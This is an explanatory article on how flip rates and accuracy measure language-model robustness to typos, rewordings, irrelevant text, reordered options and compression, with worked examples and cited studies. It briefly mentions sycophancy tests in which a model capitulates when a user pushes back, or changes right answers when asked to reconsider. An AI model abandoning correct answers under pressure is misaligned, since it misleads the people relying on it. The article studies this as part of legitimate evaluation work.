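# Flip rates versus accuracy as measures of model robustness

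## What do flip rates and perturbed accuracy count?

A language model is robust if its answers stay the same when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark text is usually clean and well edited, but users misspell words, leave out punctuation and phrase things in their own way. A robustness test tries to find out how much these differences affect a model's answers. The tester asks the model the benchmark's questions as written, asks them again after a perturbation, which is a small change that shouldn't alter the right answer, and compares the two sets of answers.

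Testers mainly report either accuracy after the change, usually beside accuracy before it, or a flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the answer changed. This division is older than today's language models. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced one image benchmark for each measure. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same run, and researchers use "flip rate" for several different quantities.

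### The paired test

Experimenters compare the model's answers to each question with and without the perturbation, keeping the model, instructions, answer key and settings the same, so each question acts as its own control. Many also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero so that it gives its most likely answer each time.

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) report an example in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 2 Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, a passage on derivatives and asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The right answer is no. The model answered yes when the question was in lower case, when it began with a capital letter, and for two paraphrases. It answered no when the question was all in capitals, and when it began with a capital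 letter but had no question mark.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 kinds of perturbation in 11 families and gives examples of the flips they cause on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A typo ("hWahc is a chemical change?") changed a model's answer from frying an egg to crushing a piece of bread. Stretched letters ("Which isss aaaa renewable resource?") changed another answer from trees to aluminum. Replacing "of" with "off" in a question about which item is not a form of precipitation changed the answer from wind to snow, and irregular spacing changed an answer from a correct statement about metals to a wrong one. Tran picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such flips happen.

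Other perturbations work on the content or the surroundings of the question:

- New names and number formats. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, swapped the characters' names in school mathematics problems, or wrote "$5" as "5 dollars".
- Equivalent statements. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, restated theorems, for instance turning √x ≥ 0 into 0 ≤ √x.
- Lay vocabulary. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, replaced medical terms with everyday ones.
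- Irrelevant text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, appended phrases such as "and true is true" to the instructions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of made-up words in front of the question.
- Reordered options. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rotated the choices of multiple-choice questions, so that each option appeared once under every letter.

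All of this assumes that the change leaves the right answer the same, which is not always true. Tran had a second language model judge whether edited versions of just six inputs kept their meaning. It judged that every layout change did, but only 74% of the word-level edits. Thomas and Thomas found four faulty paraphrases among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark, and removing them dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth. A flip on a faulty paraphrase is an error in the test rather than the model, so careful researchers check their material. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had annotators compare about 1,250 pairs of questions. The annotators judged 92–98% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, to ask exactly the same thing.

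Some tests change the meaning of the input but not the right answer. Zhao and Yang also inserted false health claims, with a notice that the claims were unsupported. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed a model an argument for a wrong option after it had answered correctly. Such tests measure resistance to misleading content rather than insensitivity to spelling changes, but the results are counted in the same way.

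### Four outcomes

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each once in its original form and once in a perturbed form. The figures are invented but plausible. Marking each answer right or wrong sorts the questions into four groups.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Wrong before** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 77 | 23 | 100 |

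In the wrong-then-wrong cell, the model repeats its wrong answer on 9 of the 15 questions and gives a different wrong answer on the other 6. Those 6 don't affect accuracy, because both answers are wrong, but they do affect any measure that counts changed answers.

Splitting that cell requires a rule for what counts as the same answer. When the options are reordered, Ok and colleagues compare the text of the chosen option, not its letter, so a model that picks A under every order has changed its answer every time. For numerical answers, Faghih and colleagues first convert equivalent forms, such as 0.25 and 1/4, into one. Free-text answers are harder to compare because two wrong replies seldom match word for word. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so a model can't switch from one wrong answer to another, and the group of 6 would be empty.

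### The measures

Every measure in the table below is a ratio or a difference of these counts. The last column shows whether calculating the measure requires the correct answers, called labels.

| Measure | Definition | On the 100 questions | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (A) | Right before, out of all | 80/100 = 80% | Yes |
| Perturbed accuracy (A′) | Right after, out of all, whatever the first answer was | 77/100 = 77% | Yes |
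| Accuracy drop | A − A′ | 3 percentage points | Yes |
| Performance drop rate | (A − A′)/A | 3/80 = 3.75% | Yes |
| Conditional flip rate (F) | Right then wrong, out of right before | 8/80 = 10% | Yes |
| Recovery rate (R) | Wrong then right, out of wrong before | 5/20 = 25% | Yes |
| Answer flip rate | Any change of answer, out of all | (8 + 5 + 6)/100 = 19% | No |
| Consistency | No change of answer, out of all | (72 + 9)/100 = 81% | No |
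| Strict accuracy | Right in every version, out of all | 72/100 = 72% | Yes |

The first four rows can be calculated from the two totals, 80 and 77. All the other rows need the question-by-question record.

That record also lets us test whether the drop in accuracy could be due to chance. The usual test for paired right-or-wrong data is McNemar's test, which Thomas and Thomas recommend for comparing two wordings. It ignores the questions with the same mark both times and checks whether the other 13 split too unevenly to be explained by chance. The statistic is the squared difference between the sizes of the two groups divided by their sum, here (8 − 5)²/(8 + 5), or about 0.69, which is below the conventional threshold of 3.84. So this three-point drop on 100 questions is not significant evidence that the perturbation lowers accuracy, even though 19 answers changed.

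The performance drop rate, which Zhu and colleagues introduced for language models, can be computed over the whole set of questions, as in the table, or for each question and then averaged. Ackerman and colleagues define it for a single question, as one minus the ratio of the score after perturbation to the score before. If the first answer is wrong, the denominator is zero. They then set the rate to zero if the second answer is also wrong, and leave it undefined if the second answer is right. Studies that average over questions skip the undefined cases. In the example, this removes the 5 recoveries and gives an average of 8/95, or 8.4%, more than double the 3.75% in the table. If a tester also leaves zero divided by zero undefined, all 20 questions with a wrong first answer drop out, and the average is 8/80, which is the conditional flip rate.

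Only the answer flip rate and consistency work without labels, because they compare the model's two answers only with each other. For example, *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of clinical AI agents, counts how often a decision such as admission or referral changes between a reference version of a case and one with different patient demographics, without judging which decision was right.

Neither of these two measures takes correctness into account. In the example, the 9 repeated errors raise consistency and the 5 recoveries lower it. A model that got every question wrong would score 100% on consistency if it gave the same answer to every version of each question. The answer flip rate also doesn't record the direction of a change. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) object that, in tests where a user pushes back, a single flip rate counts a correction and a capitulation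 alike.

Strict accuracy is 72%, lower than the 81% for consistency, because it gives no credit for repeated errors. When a question has several rewordings, the model must answer all of them correctly. The names can be confusing here too, since Thomas and Thomas's "semantic consistency rate" is strict accuracy, not consistency as the table defines it.

The noise floor is the flip rate when the tester reruns the same unperturbed input. Zhang and colleagues, who let their models answer with some randomness, estimate a floor of this kind from repeated runs on the unaltered questions and subtract it from their instability scores. The shared-correct set consists of the original questions that every model under comparison answers correctly. Thomas and Thomas's set contains 43 theorems.

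### One name, several quantities

Papers use the term "flip rate" for at least four of these counts. On the same 100 questions, these definitions give rates of 8%, 10%, 13% and 19%.

The lowest figure follows from the definition in Han and colleagues, who count a pair of questions as a flip only if the model gets the original right and the variant wrong, and then divide by all pairs. Their flip rate of 45.1% for the model Mistral-7B corresponds to 305 of 677 problems. This rate can never exceed clean accuracy, because only problems the model solved in their original form can count as flips. Their 63.1% for the same model on changed number formats therefore implies that it solved at least 63.1% of the original problems.

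Nikeghbal and colleagues count the same event but divide by the number of questions first answered correctly, which gives 10%. They call the result the "answer flip rate", which the table above uses for a different quantity. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of altered French inputs, uses the same denominator but more clearly calls these correct-to-incorrect flips. Faghih and colleagues use "prediction flip rate" for two rates, one for each direction, which are 10% and 25% in the example. Their second answer is the majority answer over all the wordings of a question, so their rates are only approximately comparable to those for a single perturbation.

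The 13% is a flip rate as defined in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024). That study kept the questions the same and compressed the model to make it more efficient to run, but the fourfold table applies just as well. It defines "flips" as changes between right and wrong in either direction, as a share of all questions. It leaves out moves from one wrong answer to another for two reasons: in free-form tasks, wrong outputs rarely match exactly, so counting these moves would inflate the figure, and in multiple-choice tasks, users may care less about them. The paper estimates that including them on multiple-choice tasks would raise its figures by about another 20–40%. In the example, including them raises the rate from 13% to 19%, a relative increase of 46%.

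Zhao and Yang count every change of answer, which gives 19%. Ok and colleagues do too, but when they test several orderings of the options, they count a question as flipped if any ordering changes the choice, which gives each question more chances to flip. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the share of predictions that change the "flip probability". Their "flip rate" is that share divided by the corresponding figure for AlexNet, an older image classifier.

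A reader can sometimes convert one version into another. Dividing the 8% by the clean accuracy of 80% gives the 10%, if the paper reports clean accuracy on the same questions. The 19% can't be calculated from the 10%, because it depends on what happened to the 20 questions that the model originally got wrong.

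## How are flip rates and accuracy related arithmetically?

A model can be right after a perturbation in two ways: it was right before and stayed right, or it was wrong before and the perturbation moved it to the right answer. A share A of the questions were right at first and a fraction 1 − F of those stay right, which makes A(1 − F) of all questions. The repaired questions make up (1 − A)R. Perturbed accuracy is the sum:

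A′ = A(1 − F) + (1 − A)R

For the 100 invented questions above, this is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77.

Perturbed accuracy is a weighted average of the model's success rate on questions it first got right (1 − F) and its success rate on questions it first got wrong (R). The weights are clean accuracy and one minus clean accuracy, so R hardly matters for a model that starts at 95% (a weight of 0.05) but matters more than F for one that starts at 40% (a weight of 0.6). The formula requires no assumptions about models or perturbations, so it holds exactly whenever all four numbers come from the same questions.

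*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the same equation for self-correction, where a model answers a question and then can revise its answer. The paper calls 1 − F the "confidence level" and R the "critique score". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct started at 71.0% accuracy, kept 91.7% of its right answers and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones. The equation gives a final accuracy of 78.1%, which matches the measured value. GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers (96.8%), but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had few wrong answers to correct and corrected only 23.9% of them.

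The models answered with some randomness, so a question could come out right on one run and wrong on the next. The equation still holds if each question counts towards F in proportion to the model's chance of getting it right at first, and towards R in proportion to its chance of getting it wrong at first. It would not hold if F and R were plain averages of the per-question rates.

Accuracy stays the same when harmful changes equal repairs, or AF = (1 − A)R, which gives A = R/(F + R). With F = 10% and R = 25%, that is about 71%. At these rates, a model that starts at 80% drops to 77%, while one that starts at 60% rises to 64%. A perturbation can therefore lower one model's accuracy and raise another's even when both have the same flip and recovery rates. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the two rates as constant over repeated rounds of revision,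 in which case accuracy approaches R/(F + R).

### The drop is a difference, the flips are a sum

Subtracting A′ from A gives the accuracy drop:

A − A′ = AF − (1 − A)R

AF is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, 8% in the example, and (1 − A)R is the share that went from wrong to right, 5%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which compares an old version of a model with its replacement, calls these changes negative and positive flips. Accuracy drops by only 3 points because the positive flips offset some of the negative ones.

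Dividing by A turns the drop into the performance drop rate:

(A − A′)/A = F − R(1 − A)/A

The performance drop rate is the conditional flip rate minus a repair term, which is the repair rate times (1 − A)/A, where A is clean accuracy. In the example it is 10% − 25% × 0.25 = 3.75%. The performance drop rate can therefore never exceed the conditional flip rate, and the two are equal only if the model repairs nothing. The repair term also depends heavily on clean accuracy, since (1 − A)/A is 0.25 when A is 80%, 1 when A is 50%, and 9 when A is 10%.

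The share of questions whose correctness changed is the sum of the same two terms, AF + (1 − A)R, or 13%. The difference between two non-negative numbers can't be larger than their sum, so accuracy can't fall or rise by more than this share. It changes by the full share only if every change in correctness goes in the same direction. The answer flip rate also counts moves between wrong answers, so it is at least as large as this share and limits the change in accuracy too. A low flip rate therefore guarantees stable accuracy, though accuracy can also be stable when the flip rate is high. Ok and colleagues apply this limit to reordered options: a model's accuracies under any two of the tested orders differ by at most its flip rate over those orders.

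Two accuracies alone give only a range for each flip rate, so they can't replace the question-by-question record. Suppose a paper reports only that accuracy fell from 80% to 77% on 100 questions. At least 3 questions must have gone from right to wrong, and at most 23 can have, because only 23 were wrong afterwards. The conditional flip rate is therefore between 3.75% (3/80) and 28.75% (23/80). The answer flip rate could be anything from 3% to 43%, since two answers to a question can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, and the model gave 20 + 23 wrong answers. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves this upper limit for two separately trained models, whose predictions can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates.

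### A model can flip less and still score worse

Take two invented models, again with 100 questions each.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (A) | 90% | 60% |
| Conditional flip rate (F) | 10% | 5% |
| Recovery rate (R) | 50% | 5% |
| Right, then wrong | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong, then right | 5 | 2 |
| Perturbed accuracy (A′) | 86% | 59% |
| Strict accuracy | 81% | 57% |
| Accuracy drop | 4 points | 1 point |
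| Performance drop rate | 4.4% | 1.7% |

Y has half the flip rate of X, a smaller accuracy drop and a smaller performance drop rate. But X answers 27 more perturbed questions correctly and gets 24 more questions right in both versions. These results are consistent because the conditional flip rate is the share of originally right answers that become wrong, regardless of how many right answers there were.

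The gap in clean accuracy is so large that flips could hardly close it. If its recovery rate stayed the same, X would have to lose 40% of its right answers before its perturbed accuracy fell to Y's 59%. Y would reach only 62% even if it never lost a right answer. On strict accuracy, A(1 − F), X similarly stays ahead until its flip rate reaches about 37%.

The numbers are invented, but Yang and colleagues report a similar pair on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When asked to reconsider, GPT-4 Turbo changed 11.6% of its right answers, against 1.3% for DeepSeek 7B Chat, a much weaker model. But GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 82.3%, while DeepSeek's rose from 47.8% to 47.9%. Asking a model to reconsider doesn't change the question, so these results illustrate the arithmetic but are little evidence of how either model handles typos.

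### The same drop can come from few flips or many

Suppose models P and Q each answer 100 questions, and both fall from 80% to 78% accuracy. P gets 2 questions wrong that it had right before, and none change from wrong to right. For Q, 12 answers change from right to wrong and 10 change from wrong to right. Both models have the same accuracy drop and the same performance drop rate (2.5%), but the conditional flip rate is 2.5% for P and 15% for Q, and strict accuracy is 78% for P and 68% for Q.

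Real results can look like Q's. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that between two compressed versions of one model, 9.12% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right, a net change of 0.58 percentage points. Singh recommends reporting the total number of changes next to the net change.

The number of flips also determines how precisely a test measures the drop in accuracy. Each question contributes 1 to the drop if it goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this value is the share of questions whose correctness changed, minus the square of the drop. On 100 questions, the standard error of the drop is about 1.4 percentage points for P and 4.7 for Q, so Q's 2-point drop could easily be a rise on another sample of questions.

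Singh uses this to calculate a sample size. Suppose a tester wants to show that two versions score within 2 points of each other, using a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success if the versions are truly equal. The tester needs about 6.18 times the share of questions whose correctness changes, divided by the square of the margin. That is around 310 questions if 2% change, as with P, and around 3,400 if 22% change, as with Q. The benchmark's difficulty affects the sample size only through how many answers flip.

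### When the model can't repair anything

The relation is much simpler if R = 0. Many tests of adversarial attacks, in which an attacker searches for a small change that makes the model fail, ensure this by skipping questions the model already gets wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, altered only the images that a classifier had labelled correctly and counted the rest as wrong both before and after the attack. Their attack success rate is the same as the conditional flip rate, since it is the share of initially correct images that the classifier got wrong after the attack.

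With no repairs, the identity reduces to

A′ = A(1 − F), or F = 1 − A′/A

A reader who knows the clean accuracy can calculate either measure from the other. Perturbed accuracy then equals strict accuracy, and the performance drop rate equals the conditional flip rate. For instance, an attack success rate of 90% reduces a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 8%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fixed the success rate at 90% and compared the distortion the attack needed to reach it.

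Flip rate and accuracy can still rank two models differently, because converting one into the other requires each model's clean accuracy. If X and Y had no repairs, their accuracies would be 81% and 57%, and Y would still have the lower flip rate.

Definitions of attack success rate also vary. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) defines the success rate of an untargeted attack, one that aims for any wrong label, as the probability that the classifier mislabels an attacked image, whether or not it was right beforehand. This equals 1 − A′, where A′ is the accuracy under attack. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 80%, and an attack flips 10% of its right answers and corrects none of its wrong ones, this rate is 28%, while the conditional flip rate is 10%. Of that 28%, 20 percentage points are images the classifier mislabeled before the attack.

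The shortcut A(1 − F) does not work for ordinary typos and rewordings, because they can make wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong. In the running example, it gives an accuracy of 72% instead of the true 77%. Using it to calculate the flip rate from the two accuracies gives 3.75% instead of 10%.

### How accuracy caps the flip rate

Accuracy also limits how often answers can change when a question has several versions. Ok and colleagues calculate this limit for their rotation test, in which a question with K options appears K times and counts as flipped if any rotation changes the model's choice.

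With N questions, the model gives NK answers. Let A stand, in this derivation only, for accuracy averaged over all K rotations rather than for accuracy on the original order. Then NK(1 − A) of the answers are wrong. A flipped question must include at least one wrong answer, since only one option is right and the model didn't choose it every time. So there can't be more flipped questions than wrong answers. Dividing by N, and noting that a share can't exceed 1, gives

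answer flip rate ≤ min(1, K(1 − A))

With four options and an average accuracy of 95%, at most 20% of questions can flip. The maximum rises to 40% at 90% accuracy and to 100% at 75% or below, where accuracy no longer limits the flip rate. With two options, each question has only two versions, so the maximum is the sum of the two error rates, as in the bound for two sets of predictions above.

A model reaches the cap only if each of its wrong answers falls on a different question. Suppose it answers 100 four-option questions in all four rotations at 90% accuracy, which leaves 40 wrong answers out of 400. If these fall on 40 different questions, 40% of the questions flip. If the model instead chooses the same wrong option every time on 10 questions, it also gives 40 wrong answers, but no questions flip. In practice, a flipped question often has several wrong answers. Ok and colleagues give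 the example of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which they asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four rotations, which was right when A was "heat" and wrong the other three times.

High accuracy caps the flip rate, but a low flip rate is possible at any accuracy, including zero. This cap does not fully explain why more accurate models flip less often, because Ok and colleagues found the same association where the cap does not restrict the flip rate.

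### Ackerman and colleagues' objection to the performance drop rate

Zhu and colleagues introduced the performance drop rate because their 13 datasets used different scores and their models started from very different levels, so a drop of 5 points could mean different things. They computed the rate from totals over a whole dataset. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) also uses totals, dividing the number of right answers after the change by the number before. Ackerman and colleagues apply the rate to single questions and object to it on two grounds.

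The performance drop rate treats rises and falls unequally. If a score falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the rate is 87.5%, but if it rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the rate is −700%. This is because the repair term in the formula above multiplies the recovery rate by 9 when the starting accuracy is 10%. A fall can never count for more than 100%, while a rise has no fixed limit, so a few large rises can dominate an average. For example, Zhu and colleagues took altered instructions that one attack method had produced against the model T5 and tested them on another model, Vicuna. The average performance drop rate was −139%, with a standard deviation of 567 percentage points, so the average is a very poor guide to a typical case.

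Ackerman and colleagues' other objection is that the rate is undefined for repaired questions. This matters more for their own data, where every original answer scores either 0 or 1. A single question can't rise from 0.1 to 0.8 under this scoring, so every rise starts from zero and is left out of the average. An attacker trying to break answers may seldom cause a rise, but they point out that ordinary variations in wording easily can.

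*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) still averages the rate question by question, as a secondary measure. Its printed formula divides the original score by the perturbed score, the reverse of Zhu and colleagues' ratio. This may be a slip, but taken literally, the formula is undefined for harmful flips and defined for repairs.

Ackerman and colleagues' alternative adapts Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the size of a difference between two proportions. For each question they take the score on the original, p, and the average score on its variants, q, and compute

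h = 2 arcsin(√q) − 2 arcsin(√p)

They divide h by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for a loss of accuracy, and average the result over questions. They also average its absolute value to measure how far scores move, regardless of direction. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 now gives −0.5, and the opposite rise gives 0.5. The measure is defined for every pair of scores, including those that start at zero, so no question has to be excluded.

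The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a difference of a given size is easier to detect statistically. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 counts as 0.295, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 0.141. Cohen's h also has conventional thresholds for effect size, which after division by π are about 0.064 for "small", 0.159 for "medium" and 0.255 for "large". These are rules of thumb from general statistics, so they don't show how much instability a particular product can tolerate.

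With one perturbation per question, the new measure reduces to quantities already in the table of four outcomes. A harmful flip counts as −1, a repair as 1 and anything else as 0. The signed average is then the accuracy drop with its sign reversed, −0.03 in the example, and the average of the absolute values is the share of questions whose correctness changed, 0.13. Half the sum of 0.13 and 0.03 is the 8% of harmful flips, and half their difference is the 5% of repairs. Both averages are needed to recover these two rates, which can't be recovered from the performance drop rate alone.

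With several variants, the signed and absolute averages are harder to interpret, because a question that fails on one variant in five counts as 0.295 rather than 0.2. Comparing the two averages is still informative. On the factual questions in PopQA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model had a signed average of −0.04 and an absolute average of 0.15, so most of the movement cancelled out.

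Ackerman and colleagues recommend their measure mainly for answers marked right or wrong, and suggest that other effect sizes may suit graded scores better. Like accuracy, their measure does not count changes from one wrong answer to another.

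## How can stable accuracy hide changed answers?

Accuracy stays level when a perturbation corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. Tran gives a small example from a study still in progress, in which swapping commonly confused words in ARC-Challenge questions had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy but changed about fifty answers on each model. Larger studies have found the same kind of cancellation after adding irrelevant text or compressing the model, and some have looked at which answers change and why.

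### Irrelevant text before the question

The most detailed evidence comes from the July 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). They put a text made of random strings of three to eight letters in front of each question. There were ten such texts, each 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit).

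Eight models each answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. The temperature was 1, so answers varied from run to run. The experimenters turned reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level if a model didn't allow that. The share of right answers to a question in each condition estimates the model's chance of getting it right.

Let Δᵢ be the change in that chance for question i, averaged over the ten texts. The study's two measures are

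instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = −(average Δᵢ over the tenth of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

If a model gets a question right in 14 of 20 runs without the text and in 9 of 20 with it, Δᵢ is −25 percentage points. If accuracy on another question rises by 25 points, accuracy over the two is unchanged but instability is 25 points. For a model that was always right or always wrong on each question, instability would be the share of questions whose correctness changed. The measure can miss changes when some texts raise accuracy on a question and others lower it, because these effects can average out to zero.

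The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, with the noise floor subtracted from the last two columns.

| Model | Accuracy without the text (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
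| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Overall accuracy changed by 0.3 points or less for four of the eight models, but those models lost between 10 and 21 points on their worst tenth of questions. Gpt-5.4 lost 26.2 points on a tenth of the questions, which by itself would lower its overall accuracy by 2.6 points. Its overall accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, so its accuracy on the other nine-tenths must have risen slightly.

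The contrast between gpt-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 holds on other datasets. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-5.5 lost 12.2 points on its worst tenth, its largest such loss on any dataset, while Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2. On SimpleQA, Mistral-Large-3's accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, from 28.7%, although its worst tenth fell by 51.6. Low figures can also result from low initial accuracy. For example, gpt-4.1 had an instability of 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it initially got only 3.8% of the questions right.

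Picking the worst questions and measuring their losses on the same runs exaggerates the losses, because some questions look bad by chance. The experimenters therefore picked the worst tenth using half of the runs and measured the loss on the other half. The loss for gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro was then 29.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.9 to 38.1, so chance doesn't explain it. A test on smaller models avoided sampling by reading the probability that each model gave to the right option. With 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the accuracy of gemma-4-12B-it on MMLU changed by 0.1 points, while its worst tenth of questions lost 40.7 points.

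Turning reasoning off probably made the effect larger than it would be in much ordinary use. Even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced both measures for gpt-5.4. Asking gpt-4.1 to work step by step cut its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. The smaller improvement on SimpleQA fits the kinds of mistake involved. In the MMLU-Pro questions where gpt-5.4 got much worse, about 62% of the new errors were calculation slips, which working step by step can catch, while on SimpleQA nearly all were false facts.

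### Different models change on different questions

Zhang and colleagues found almost no overlap between models in the questions that irrelevant text disrupted, so a tester could not solve the problem by finding those questions once and removing or rewriting them. The average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. They also compared lists of the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions that each model lost most on. For a typical pair of models, 9% of the questions on at least one list were on both, compared with about 5% for lists drawn at random.

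Each model has its own fairly stable set of fragile questions. When the experimenters split one model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro. They calculate that with measurements this repeatable, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22, so noise does not explain why the observed correlation is near zero.

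These questions are hard to identify in advance. Ambiguous wording, as judged by three other models, predicted neither the size nor the direction of gpt-5.4's changes. Questions that gpt-5.4 itself was uncertain about, getting them right on some runs and wrong on others, tended to change more, with a modest rank correlation of 0.21. This uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would be for better or worse.

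### Compressed models

Researchers had already seen the same cancellation in compressed models. The usual compression method is quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues used seven benchmarks to compare models quantized under six schemes with the originals. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. Similarly, removing more and more of a model's last layers barely changed accuracy, but flips rose almost linearly.

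It is puzzling that changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right should balance. Models usually start with more right answers than wrong ones, and on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the "top margin", the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the margin for Llama 2 70B averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances more easily change answers with narrow margins, so 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of the model's wrong answers and only 5.0% of its right ones.

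That is not quite enough to keep accuracy stable. At these rates, a model that starts at 60% accuracy would turn 3 right answers in every 100 questions into wrong ones and change 5.3 of its wrong answers. To make up the loss, 3 of those 5.3, or 57%, would have to change to the right option. The study reports that changed wrong answers become right more often than the one time in three expected by chance, which makes sense if the right option is often the model's second choice.

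In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed reward models, which score answers so that a system can choose the better one. They tested the models on pairs of answers. After 4-bit compression, one small model changed its choice on 119 of 2,985 pairs. Of these choices, 60 went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy only fell from 88.41% to 88.38%. Compression made 2.3% of about 2,639 right choices wrong and corrected 17% of about 346 wrong ones.

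The paper models compression as random noise added to the difference between the two scores. If that difference is m and the noise has standard deviation σ, the chance of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% for an exact tie, 16% when the difference equals σ, and 2.3% when it is twice σ. In all 30 combinations of reward model and compression method, at least 89% of flips occurred within 2σ of a tie. The formula overestimated the total number of flips every time, typically by 20–45%. It failed for some language models used as judges, which flipped even on choices with wide margins.

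Other 2026 studies support the idea that near ties behave like coin tosses. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined the individual tokens two models chose while solving mathematics problems, and found that compression changed 47% of one model's choices and 51% of the other's when the margin was below 0.1. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that compression narrowed the margin at near ties about as often as it widened it. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) provide some causal evidence in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. When they trained a model to be less certain before compressing it, more of its responses flipped.

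Noise with no preferred direction can still change accuracy. Under another compression method, the smallest reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested changed 265 choices from right to wrong and 101 from wrong to right, which lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that changed nearly the same share of its token choices on GSM8K. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

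A common shortcut for choosing between compressed models is to measure how far each one's word probabilities have moved from the original's. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Displacement Is Not Direction*. Among 17 versions of a Qwen model that were close to the original, the distance closely tracked the number of changes (rank correlation 0.94) but had no rank correlation with the overall score (0.00), so it didn't show whether a model had got better or worse.

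Two versions with equal accuracy may also get different questions right. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two versions each score 60%, the share of questions they both get right may be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

### The same flip rate with different losses

Models with similar flip rates can also lose different amounts of accuracy, as the public health study by Zhao and Yang shows. They put false health claims, marked as unsupported, before 300 questions: 100 about biomedical research, 100 from medical exams, and 100 about a tweet's attitude towards COVID-19 vaccines. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points, from 60% to 54%, and GPT-4.1-Nano's by 8, from 66% to 58%.

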